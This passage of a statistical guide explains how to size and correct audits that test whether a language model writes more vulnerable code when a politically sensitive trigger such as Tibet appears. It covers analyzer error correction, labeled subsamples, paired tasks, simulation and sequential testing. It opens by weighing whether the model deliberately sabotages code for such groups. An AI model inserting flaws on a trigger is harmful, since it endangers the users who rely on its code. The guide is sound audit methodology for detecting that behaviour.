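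In the Washington Post passage on Slashdot, CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers and other experts give three possible explanations. The model may be sabotaging code under government directives, it may have learned from poorer code associated with places like Tibet, or it may infer on its own that a rebellious region should get flawed code. A Slashdot commenter suggests a simpler one, that any irrelevant detail distracts the model. All four explanations predict a higher vulnerability rate, so more completions of the same two prompts can't distinguish between them.

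Other comparisons can help separate the possible causes. If distraction is the cause, neutral phrases of the same form should have a similar effect. If poor training data is the cause, the rate should also rise for regions that are equally rare in the data but not politically sensitive. Each comparison needs its own sample size calculation, and the differences may be smaller than the original rise. If a neutral region produced half of the 8.2-point rise, distinguishing its 23.1% rate from Tibet's 27.2% would take about 1,750 completions per arm.

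Even then, a rise specific to politically sensitive groups could result from either deliberate sabotage or an unintended effect of political training. Booz Allen likewise said that its evidence did not show deliberate insertion, according to Help Net Security. To establish intent, investigators would need evidence about how the developer trained the model, such as training data that rewards flawed code for particular groups.

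## Adding human-checked labels to analyzer results

CrowdStrike had a person check 85 of its judge's verdicts, but used those labels only to describe the judge's accuracy. An auditor can also use reference labels to correct the measured rates. How much this helps depends on which completions get the labels. (Unless a source is named, the figures for code audits below are the writer's own arithmetic. They treat completions as independent and, where no other tool is named, assume an analyzer with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%, so J is 0.5.)

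### Correcting the flag rates

In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a method for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Their estimator solves the flag-rate equation for the true rate:

estimated rate = (flag rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

In the running example, a flag rate of 30% gives (0.30 − 0.10) / 0.5, or 40%, and a flag rate of 32.5% gives 45%. If the analyzer is equally accurate in both arms, the specificity term cancels when the auditor subtracts one rate from the other:

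estimated rise = (p2′ − p1′) / J

Correcting the analyzer results with human-checked labels removes the bias but does not restore statistical power. With 1,531 completions per arm, a typical 95% confidence interval for the difference in flag rates is −0.8 to 5.8 percentage points. After correction, the interval for the rise in the vulnerability rate is −1.6 to 11.6 points, and both intervals include zero.

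The auditor also has to estimate J from labeled code, which adds uncertainty of its own. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the variance for a comparison of two models that share one set of labels. In the notation used here, it is

variance of the estimated rise = [variance of the flag-rate difference + (estimated rise)² × variance of J] / J²

where the variance of J is Se(1 − Se) divided by the number of vulnerable completions in the labeled set, plus Sp(1 − Sp) divided by the number of sound ones. With 5,393 scanned completions per arm and 200 labeled ones, 80 of them vulnerable, the margin around a five-point rise grows only from ±3.5 to ±3.7 points. The added term vanishes when there is no rise, so uncertainty about J has little effect on whether the auditor detects a difference.

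Uncertainty in J matters more for estimating the size of the rise than for detecting it, especially when J is small. If the analyzer were as accurate as CodeQL was on GPT-4o's code, 200 labels would narrow J only to between about 0.11 and 0.35. A flag-rate difference of 1.2 points could then mean a rise of 3 to 10 points, even before allowing for sampling error in the flags.

The correction is also much less precise for a single rate, because errors in the estimated specificity no longer cancel. If the auditor uses 200 random labels to correct the baseline flag rate, the margin is ±10.7 points even with unlimited scanning. Counting the vulnerable completions among those 200, without using the analyzer, gives a margin of ±6.8 points.

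Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out when the corrected estimate has a smaller variance than human labels alone. For large random samples, their condition is equivalent to φ² being at least 0.5, where φ is the correlation between flag and label. The example analyzer's φ² is 0.29. None of the seven language model judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of model answers, met the condition, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

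### Combining many flags with a random labeled sample

A better method uses the labels directly. The auditor scans N completions in an arm, draws m of them at random and has experts label those. The labeled sample shows what share of flagged code is vulnerable (P) and what share of unflagged code is vulnerable (M). If f is the flag rate among all N completions, the estimated vulnerability rate is

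p = f·P + (1 − f)·M

In the baseline arm, P is 80% and M is about 23%. If by chance the analyzer flagged 33% of the labeled sample but only 30% of all the scanned code, the labels alone would give an estimated vulnerability rate of 41.7%. Weighting P and M by the 30% flag rate corrects the estimate to 40%.

Adding human-checked labels to analyzer results is a form of *double sampling*, which *Adjusting for Misclassification* (2013), a paper on counting American farms, traces to Tenenbein's work of 1970 and 1972. Tenenbein classified one sample with both an accurate and an error-prone method, and a second sample with only the error-prone one.

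The variance follows from splitting each label into two parts. One part is the prediction from the flag, which is P for flagged code and M for unflagged code. The other is the label minus that prediction. The two parts are uncorrelated. If σ² is the variance of a label, p(1 − p), the prediction has variance φ²σ² and the remainder has variance (1 − φ²)σ². The auditor can average the prediction over all N scanned completions, but can average the remainder only over the m labeled ones. In large samples, the variance of the estimated rate is therefore

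σ²[(1 − φ²)/m + φ²/N]

If m equals N, this is the ordinary variance σ²/N. As N grows without limit, the second term approaches zero but the first remains. In the running example, even unlimited scanning reduces the number of labels per arm by only 29%, from 1,531 to 1,531 × (1 − 0.286), or about 1,094. With 5,393 scanned completions per arm, the auditor needs about 1,190 labels.

An audit needs only 5,393 flags and no labels if it assumes that the analyzer is equally accurate in both arms. Using a labeled sample to measure P and M separately in each arm removes the need for that assumption, but it requires labeling 1,094 completions even with unlimited flags.

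*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name that generalizes this idea to scores and other outcomes. The basic version takes the average prediction over all the data and corrects it by the average error in the labeled sample. In the baseline arm, flags understate the vulnerability rate by ten points in the labeled sample, so the auditor adds ten points to the flag rate. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the flags by a weight λ, chosen to minimize the estimate's variance. When the flags predict vulnerabilities poorly, λ is near zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the labels.

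Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compare these methods for yes-or-no labels on a random sample in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They prove that, in large samples, PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as the weighted estimator above and that no standard estimator is more precise. Basic prediction-powered inference has a larger variance, and Rogan–Gladen's is larger still. In the running example with unlimited scanning, basic prediction-powered inference needs about 1,350 labels per arm instead of 1,094. With an analyzer like CodeQL, it would need about 20% more labels than an audit that ignored the flags, so the choice of λ matters.

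### How much help to expect from the flags

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, expresses the same variance as an effective number of labels:

effective labels = m / [1 − φ²(1 − m/N)]

In Arawjo's simulations, a φ² of 0.4 made each human label worth about 1.6 labels on average. Below 0.2, the gain was too small to rely on. Arawjo recommends aiming for a φ² of at least 0.4 and dropping the automated judge if φ² is below 0.2.

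By that rule, ordinary analyzers would probably save few labels. On GPT-4o's code, φ² was about 0.08 for CodeQL and 0.05 for Semgrep, so even unlimited scanning would save at most 8% of the labels. The language model judge in CrowdStrike's study did much better, with accuracy and F1 that imply a φ² of roughly two thirds on the validation sample. That would reduce the 1,531 labels per arm to a little over 500.

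Even these gains can disappear when the labeled sample is small, because the auditor has to estimate λ or the shares P and M from the same labels. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that PPI++ beats using the labels alone only above a minimum correlation and a minimum sample size. If flags and labels are uncorrelated, PPI++ always does worse.

Chen and colleagues' test on real votes seems to be a case of this. They used two language models to judge three pairs of chatbots, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, and kept 10% of the human votes as labels. Rogan–Gladen produced 90% confidence intervals 76 to 96 points wide, which give almost no information about a win rate. The PPI++ intervals were much narrower, at 27 to 30 points, but an ordinary interval from the 41 to 49 labels per pair alone would have been only about 23 to 26 points wide, so the judges seem to have added nothing. In a trigger audit with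 a thousand labels per arm, estimating λ loses very little precision, and the main limit is φ².

### Can one labeled set serve both arms?

Labeling only baseline completions and applying the results to both arms would halve the labeling work, but the weighted estimator requires separate labels for each arm. This is true even if the analyzer is equally accurate in both, because P and M change with the vulnerability rate. Applying the baseline values of 80% and 23% to the trigger arm's flag rate of 32.5% gives a vulnerability rate of 41.4%, so the auditor would report a rise of 1.4 points instead of five.

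Rogan–Gladen avoids this problem because sensitivity and specificity don't depend on how common vulnerabilities are, which is the main reason Lee, Zeng and colleagues prefer it. They simulated a test set in which 50% of answers were correct, and varied the share of correct answers in the labeled set from 25% to 75%. Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased, while prediction-powered inference did not. This doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues, who assume that the labels come from a random sample of the data being measured. An auditor can meet that assumption by labeling code from both arms.

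The result from Lee, Zeng and colleagues also assumes that the judge's errors depend only on whether the answer is correct. If the errors also depend on which model wrote the answer, a shared labeled set can be badly misleading. Fiedler tested this with two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro. The judge saw each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The labels for the shared correction came only from Qwen's answers.

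| Estimate of Gemma's lead over Qwen, Mistral Large as judge | Biology | Math |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | +0.3 points |
| Uncorrected judge | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared labels | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan–Gladen, labels for each model | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) |
| PPI++, labels for each model | +14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) |

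In biology, the judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma, and the shared correction made an already wrong estimate much worse. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the difference, and its interval narrowly missed the true value. Fiedler used one random split of the questions, so an unlucky set of labels may explain some of these results.

The math result is more worrying for an auditor because the warning signs were weaker. The difference in J was only 0.12, and its confidence interval included zero, yet the shared correction showed a clear lead for Qwen when the models were practically tied. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them. He considers a small difference necessary but not sufficient for sharing labels safely.

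Fiedler proves that PPI++ can share labels between models without bias only with λ = 1/J, and that PPI++ is then the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Any difference in the judge's errors between the models then enters the comparison divided by J.

Differential error causes the same problem in a trigger audit. In the earlier example, 40% of completions were vulnerable in both arms, but specificity was only 88% in the trigger arm, so correcting with baseline labels gave a false rise of 2.4 points. With labels from both arms, the auditor finds that P in the trigger arm is 76.9%, not 80%. Weighting by the trigger arm's flag rate then gives a vulnerability rate of 40%, and the false rise disappears.

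Checking the analyzer's accuracy in each arm and then sharing the labels anyway works poorly. With 1,190 labels per arm, the auditor could measure the difference in J only to within about 0.07. If the analyzer's sensitivity were 0.07 higher in the trigger arm, the shared correction would overstate the rise by 6.3 points, which is more than the rise the audit is meant to detect. Using Rogan–Gladen separately in each arm removes that bias but requires about 3,860 labels per arm, even with unlimited scanning, so it is better to label 1,531 completions per arm and ignore the analyzer.

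The correction is still needed when a judge's overall agreement with human labels is high. In Arawjo's simulations, a yes-or-no judge could have a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 and still produce about 37% false positives. Arawjo also built an artificial example in which a judge favored long texts and a new prompt made the texts shorter but better. The judge's scores showed no difference between the versions. With labels for 15 randomly chosen texts per version, the corrected estimate was an improvement of 1.4 points on a 25-point scale, close to the true 1.5.

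Labels protect against unequal analyzer errors only if the auditor chooses which completions to label at random in each arm. If the same tasks go to both arms, the auditor should draw tasks at random and label their completions in both. The reviewers shouldn't know which arm a completion came from, since knowing could make their errors differ between the arms. If the auditor adjusts the analyzer's rules or the judge's prompt, they should use other code, because tuning on the labeled sample makes the tool look more accurate than it is.

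### Reviewing only the flagged code

Experts can also review all the flagged completions and no others. This approach lowered the smallest detectable difference from 7.6 points to 5.7 in the 2,512-patient clinical trial that used a text classifier to find recorded goals-of-care conversations.

Lee and colleagues originally planned for 2,000 patients without allowing for classifier errors. They chose the final method after enrollment ended but before they knew the trial's results. They estimated that reading all the records would take about 3,000 hours and cost $195,000, while reviewing 7,494 flagged passages took 34 hours. The reviewers read the passages in random order without knowing which group a patient belonged to.

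The full saving was smaller, because the team also spent 491 hours labeling records to train and test the classifier and more than 500 hours developing it. A code auditor can use an existing analyzer but still has to measure how much it misses.

If reviewers correctly dismiss every false positive, specificity rises to 100%, and the auditor in the running example would need 3,310 completions per arm instead of 5,393. Reviewers would read only the roughly 1,030 of these that the analyzer flagged. But the analyzer doesn't flag 16 of every 40 vulnerable baseline completions, so nobody reviews them. The confirmed rates are 24% and 27%, a rise of three points instead of five. The auditor can't correct this underestimate using the reviewed code, because that code doesn't show how many vulnerabilities the analyzer missed.

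Reviewing flagged code also does not help when a trigger adds flaws the analyzer rarely catches. If the analyzer flags only 20% of them, a five-point rise looks like a one-point rise after review. Labeling a random sample of unflagged code would reveal missed flaws.

Lowering the analyzer's threshold catches more cases but can greatly increase the amount reviewers must read. Lee and colleagues estimated that their method caught 92.6% of the patients with a recorded conversation. To catch all of them, reviewers would have had to read about 1.2 million passages. The 92.6% estimate has a margin of about seven points either way because only 54 of the 159 patients in the validation sample had such a conversation.

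Reviewing individual warnings can lower sensitivity. Lee and colleagues point out that a patient's only flagged passage may be a false positive while the real conversation is in a passage that the classifier missed. The classifier alone would count that patient correctly by accident, but a reviewer who checked only the flagged passage would remove the patient from the count. The same happens when an analyzer gives a false warning about a program that contains a different, unflagged vulnerability. Reviewers should therefore check the whole completion, not just the warning.

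### What each design costs

The cheapest design depends on the ratio of the cost of a label to the cost of generating and scanning one completion. The break-even ratio is 1/φ² − 1, or 2.5 in the running example. Below that ratio, labeling everything is cheapest. Above it, using only the analyzer's flags is cheapest, provided that the analyzer is equally accurate in both arms. A labeled subsample then costs less than labeling everything, but never less than using only flags. *Random Sampling in an Age of Automation* (2014) derives a similar condition for automated annotation and notes that an accurate classifier can be worth using even when human labels are fairly cheap.

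Expert review of a program will usually cost far more than 2.5 completions. The table assumes a ratio of 50.

| Design | Scanned per arm | Labeled per arm | Cost per arm, in scanned completions | Must be equal in both arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags only | 5,393 | 0 | about 5,400 | Sensitivity and specificity |
| Review of flagged code | 3,310 | about 1,030 | about 55,000 | Sensitivity |
| Random labeled subsample | 5,393 | about 1,190 | about 64,900 | Nothing |
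| Everything labeled | 1,531 | 1,531 | about 78,100 | Nothing |

The best number of scanned completions per label is √(c·φ²/(1 − φ²)), where c is the cost ratio. For a ratio of 50, this is about 4.5, close to the design in the table. Labeling a subsample costs 17% less than labeling everything, but 12 times as much as using only flags. Most of that extra cost is for protection against differential error. With an analyzer as weak as CodeQL was on GPT-4o's code, the subsample would save less than 8%, and labeling every completion would be simpler.

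## A full calculation from pilot data to number of completions

An audit with an imperfect analyzer needs 5,393 completions per arm if the completions are independent. When every task goes to both arms, 146 tasks are enough, provided the labels are correct. Most audits have both repeated completions and analyzer errors, so the auditor has to combine the two calculations.

The first step is to fix the smallest rise that matters, the false alarm risk and the power. In the running example these are five points from a baseline of 40%, 5% two-sided, and 80%. The auditor can estimate everything else from a pilot. (Figures for code audits are again the writer's own arithmetic, and none of them comes from a simulation.)

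### One formula for repetition and analyzer errors

An analyzer that is equally accurate on all tasks shrinks every difference in vulnerability rates to J times its true size. The average rise in the flag rate is therefore JΔ, and the standard deviation of the rise across tasks is Jω.

A single flag has variance p′(1 − p′), where p′ is the baseline flag rate. Differences between tasks account for J²ρp(1 − p) of this, and the rest is chance variation among completions of the same task. With these values, the formula for paired tasks becomes

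tasks needed = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × [J²ω² + 2(p′(1 − p′) − J²ρp(1 − p))/K] / (J²Δ²)

With a sensitivity of 60%, a specificity of 90%, ρ = 0.5, ω = 15 points and K = 10, the bracketed term is 0.0056 + 0.0360 and J²Δ² is 0.000625. This requires 523 tasks, or 5,230 completions per arm.

As K grows, the second term in the bracket approaches zero, and the J² in the first term cancels the J² in the denominator. The minimum of about 71 tasks is therefore the same for any analyzer whose accuracy does not vary between tasks, but a less accurate analyzer needs more completions per task to get near that minimum. An audit with 80 tasks needs 81 completions per task in each arm if the labels are correct, and about 480 if they come from this analyzer.

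### What the pilot has to measure

Suppose the auditor sends 50 tasks to the model ten times in each arm and scans the 1,000 completions. For each task, the auditor computes the flag rate in each arm and the difference between them. The auditor also uses these data to estimate the chance variance of a single flag, by computing q(1 − q) × K/(K − 1) for a task with flag rate q and averaging over the tasks. The table shows how invented pilot results lead to the running example's values, using J = 0.5 and a chance variance of 0.18 in each arm.

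| Pilot result | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline flag rate, 30% | (0.30 − 0.10) / 0.5 | p = 40% |
| Variance of the baseline flag rates across tasks, 0.048 | (0.048 − 0.18/10) / (0.5² × 0.24) | ρ = 0.5 |
| Variance of the differences between arms, 0.0416 | √(0.0416 − 2 × 0.18/10) / 0.5 | ω = 15 points |

The subtraction in the last row is easy to forget. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* estimates ω directly from the average scores per question, which works when the earlier data has very many answers to each question. Ten completions are too few, because chance accounts for 86% of the variance of the differences. Without the subtraction, ω would be estimated at 41 points.

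Even with it, 50 tasks give a poor estimate of ω, and values from zero to about 34 points would be compatible with this pilot. Medical researchers have the same problem when they assign whole hospitals or villages to a treatment. Tishkovskaya, Sutton and colleagues (2023), in *Determining the sample size for a cluster-randomised trial using knowledge elicitation*, warn that the sample size is very sensitive to the intraclass correlation and that the available estimates often come from small studies with few clusters. Errors in ρ matter less in a paired audit. If the true ρ were 0.74 instead of 0.5, the auditor would need 487 tasks, a change of only 7%.

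The auditor can also avoid estimating ω by using the same K in the pilot and in the audit. The variance of the differences, written D, then already contains both terms of the bracket, and the formula shortens to

tasks needed = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × D / (JΔ)²

With 50 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for D runs from about 30% below the estimate to 55% above it, which gives a range of 365 to 812 tasks. The interval assumes that the differences follow a bell curve. It should be wider if the trigger acts strongly on a few tasks.

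Estimating J requires reference labels from the same kind of task as the audit, because Lunghi and colleagues measured sensitivities ranging from about 4% on one set of tasks to 94% on another. If experts label four of the ten completions for each task and arm, the auditor has 400 labels and can estimate J to within about 0.08, provided the analyzer's errors are independent. Given that uncertainty alone, the required number of tasks ranges from 389 to 741.

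The labels should also show whether the analyzer is equally accurate in both arms, but 200 labels per arm measure the difference in J only to within about 0.17. A pilot of this size will detect a very large difference but miss a smaller one that could still create a false five-point rise or hide a real one. If accuracy clearly differs, the main audit needs a labeled sample from both arms.

### Choosing the number of completions per task

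| Completions per task and arm (K) | Tasks, correct labels | Tasks, Se 60% and Sp 90% | Completions per arm, Se 60% and Sp 90% | Tasks, Se 34% and Sp 89.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 825 | 4,592 | 4,592 | 17,837 |
| 5 | 222 | 975 | 4,875 | 3,624 |
| 10 | 146 | 523 | 5,230 | 1,848 |
| 20 | 109 | 297 | 5,940 | 959 |
| 50 | 86 | 162 | 8,100 | 426 |

The last column uses CodeQL's accuracy on GPT-4o's code, from Firouzi and Ghafari's study. At that accuracy, with ten completions per task, each arm would need 18,480 completions.

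Analyzer errors make repetition more worthwhile, because under the formula's assumptions they are one more source of chance variation that averages out within a task. If writing a task costs as much as c completions, the cheapest design has

K = √(c × [p′(1 − p′) − J²ρp(1 − p)] / (J²ω²))

When adding a task takes the same resources as generating 19 completions, the best K is about 10 with correct labels and about 25 with the analyzer (J = 0.5). With the analyzer, the design with K = 25 needs 252 tasks and 12,600 completions in all, which is 271 fewer tasks to write but 2,140 more completions than with K = 10.

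*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives a similar trade-off for language model judges and adds a correction for fixed benchmarks. If the auditor draws M tasks at random from a collection of N and makes a claim only about that collection, the variance between tasks is multiplied by 1 − M/N. For a collection of 300 tasks and K = 50, the correction lowers the requirement from 162 tasks to 131.

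### When the analyzer repeats its mistakes

The combined formula assumes that the analyzer's errors are independent across completions of a task. This is doubtful because a model often writes nearly the same code each time, and a static analyzer returns the same result for identical code, as CodeQL and Semgrep did with GPT-4o's flawed redirect check.

Language model judges also repeat their errors, at least when they judge the same text more than once. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven models judge each of 250 answers ten times. On the half of the benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the ten verdicts carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. A statistical model that assumed independence produced 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate that excluded the value computed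 from human labels in all 42 settings.

To allow for repeated errors, the auditor can describe the flags directly. Write ω′ for the standard deviation of the rise in flag rates across tasks and ρ′ for the intraclass correlation of the flags. Then

tasks needed = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × [ω′² + 2p′(1 − p′)(1 − ρ′)/K] / (JΔ)²

Suppose, as an extreme case, that the analyzer always catches flaws on 60% of tasks and never on the others, and that it flags all sound code on 10% of tasks and none on the others. Its average sensitivity and specificity are still 60% and 90%. If these errors are unrelated to the tasks' vulnerability rates and rises, the audit with K = 10 needs 350 tasks instead of 523. It needs fewer tasks because the flags within a task are more alike, and because mistakes that occur in both arms cancel when the auditor subtracts one arm's rate from the other's.

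But the analyzer can now detect the rise only on tasks whose flaws it recognizes, so the differences vary more from task to task. The minimum number of tasks grows from 71 to 175, so a plan for 162 tasks with 50 completions each would be too small. When errors are repeated, it is therefore better to use more tasks and fewer completions of each.

The short formula with D already accounts for this because D comes from the flags themselves, but the estimate of J does not. If the analyzer makes the same mistake on every completion of a task, 200 labels from 50 tasks give little more information about J than 50 independent labels.

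### Checking the plan by simulation

A simulation tests the plan on invented data for which the auditor knows the truth. Lee and colleagues drew true outcomes for their trial's patients, drew observed outcomes from them using the classifier's sensitivity and specificity, and counted how often the test found a difference. A code auditor has to add the tasks. The power function in the software library by Chandrahas can simulate items of shared difficulty, but the accompanying paper calls its correlation setting only indicative, so a purpose-built script is safer. For the plan with 523 tasks, it would work as follows:

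1. Draw a baseline vulnerability rate for each task from a beta distribution with parameters 0.4 and 0.6. The average is 40% and ρ is 0.5.
2. Draw the rises. Let the trigger affect each task with probability 2/15, and on affected tasks let it spoil 62.5% of the completions that would otherwise be secure. This gives an average rise of five points and an ω of 15.
3. Draw ten true outcomes per task in each arm, using the task's rate for that arm.
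4. Draw the flags. Flag each vulnerable completion with probability 60% and each sound one with probability 10%.
5. Apply the planned test to the 523 differences in flag rates, and record whether it reports a difference at the 5% level.
6. Repeat steps 1 to 5 10,000 times and count the rejections. Their share is the estimated power, accurate to within about 0.8 points.

Step 2 avoids the common mistake of adding a random rise to each task's baseline rate and cutting off the results at 0% and 100%. Many tasks here have baseline rates close to those limits, so the cutoff would change the average rise, and the simulation would test a different effect from the planned one.

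The result should be close to 79%, slightly below the target, because the formula uses the baseline arm's variance for both arms. The trigger arm varies a little more with this kind of trigger, and using each arm's own variance gives 534 tasks.

The auditor should then run the script again without step 2, so that the trigger has no effect. About 5% of the simulated audits should report a difference. A clearly higher share suggests a mistake in the test, such as treating completions as independent.

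A third run should keep the vulnerability rates equal but lower the analyzer's specificity in the trigger arm to 88%. By calculation, about 30% of these audits will report a difference, even though the trigger adds no vulnerabilities. The auditor can vary the specificity in that arm to see how much differential error the plan tolerates. The auditor can also check the effect of repeated mistakes by changing step 4 to draw the analyzer's verdicts once per task.

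### Updating the plan without looking at the difference

A pilot with 50 tasks leaves the required number of tasks uncertain by hundreds, but the auditor can correct the plan during the main audit. Medical statisticians call this *sample size re-estimation*. The US drug regulator's guidance *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (FDA, 2019) describes a trial of a drug for head injuries whose planners were unsure how patients on placebo would fare. After an interim analysis of the pooled outcomes, which ignored who had received the drug, they raised the sample size from 400 to 450. According to the guidance, such adjustments have little or no effect on the false alarm risk if the planners specify the rule in advance.

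In a paired audit, a script can remove the sign of each task's difference in flag rates by squaring it before averaging. The average square equals D plus the square of the average difference, so it overstates D by only 1.5% in the running example. If the trigger has no effect, a difference of any given size is equally likely to be positive or negative, so a rule that uses only the sizes leaves the false alarm risk of a sign-flip permutation test at 5%.

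For example, the auditor might decide beforehand to recalculate the sample size once, after 260 tasks, and to run at least 523 tasks and at most 1,000. By then the auditor knows D to within about 17%. If the average square is 0.055 instead of the expected 0.042, the audit continues to 691 tasks. The first 260 tasks stay in the final analysis, as in the internal pilot method that *Sample size recalculation based on the overall success rate* traces to Wittes and Brittain (1990).

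The auditor must keep the smallest rise that matters at the planned five points. Replacing it with the rise observed so far would make the sample size depend on the difference being tested.

*Maximum type I error rate inflation from sample size reassessment* shows that adjusting the sample size can raise the false alarm risk even when the arms are hidden, if the treatment affects some other outcome. In a code audit, a trigger might make the code longer without making it less secure, and anyone who saw the individual completions could then guess their arms. It is safest to have the script apply the rule and print only the new number of tasks.

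One recalculation is usually enough. Hemming, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Interim data monitoring in cluster randomised trials*, note that more re-estimations lead to more false alarms and that interim estimates in clustered trials often remain very uncertain.

### Testing until the result is significant

The threshold of 1.96 standard errors gives a 5% false alarm risk for one test at a planned sample size. Testing repeatedly and stopping at the first significant result raises that risk. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* lists the overall false alarm risk for equally spaced tests at the 5% level as 8% for two tests, 14% for five, 19% for ten and 25% for twenty. An auditor who planned for 523 tasks but tested after every 26 would thus report a difference for about one in four harmless triggers.

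With unlimited data, such an auditor would eventually find a significant difference for every trigger. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) also simulated a rule that looks more careful: stop only when the result is significant and a sample size calculator, given the effect observed so far, shows there are enough data. With 10,000 observations, the false alarm risk was still more than twice the intended 5%. A sample size calculation protects against false alarms only if its result doesn't depend on the observed difference.

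Stopping early also exaggerates real effects, because the audit is most likely to end when chance has pushed the difference upward.

Auditors who want the option to stop early can use a *group sequential design*, in which they fix the times of the interim tests beforehand and use stricter thresholds. The FDA guidance estimates that one interim test halfway through, with a common stopping rule, lowers the average sample size by about 15% if the effect is as large as planned. Hemming and colleagues describe a simpler option, which is to stop early only if the p-value is below 0.001 and otherwise to test at the end as planned.

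Tests based on *e-values*, a measure of evidence that remains valid under continuous monitoring, let the auditor stop at any time. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) extends them to audits in which the tester chooses new cases based on earlier results. According to *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026), the savings in samples and evaluation time often outweigh the drawbacks of repeated checks. However, an audit that doesn't stop early may need more completions than a fixed design.

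### How each input changes the total

The table varies one input at a time and keeps the others at their values in the 523-task plan. The smallest rise to be detected and the analyzer's accuracy affect the sample size most, while ρ has very little effect.

| Input changed | Tasks | Completions in both arms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 523 | 10,460 |
| Smallest rise 2.5 points instead of 5 | 2,091 | 41,820 |
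| Smallest rise 10 points | 131 | 2,620 |
| Baseline rate 20% instead of 40% | 423 | 8,460 |
| Baseline rate 60% | 599 | 11,980 |
| ρ = 0.25 instead of 0.5 | 561 | 11,220 |
| ρ = 0.74 | 487 | 9,740 |
| ω = 0 instead of 15 points | 453 | 9,060 |
| ω = 30 points | 735 | 14,700 |
| Sensitivity 40% instead of 60% | 1,193 | 23,860 |
| Sensitivity 80% | 298 | 5,960 |
| Specificity 80% instead of 90% | 900 | 18,000 |
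| Specificity 100% | 314 | 6,280 |
| Correct labels | 146 | 2,920 |
| One completion per task and arm instead of 10 | 4,592 | 9,184 |
| 50 completions per task and arm | 162 | 16,200 |
| Power 90% instead of 80% | 700 | 14,000 |
| False alarm risk 1% instead of 5% | 778 | 15,560 |
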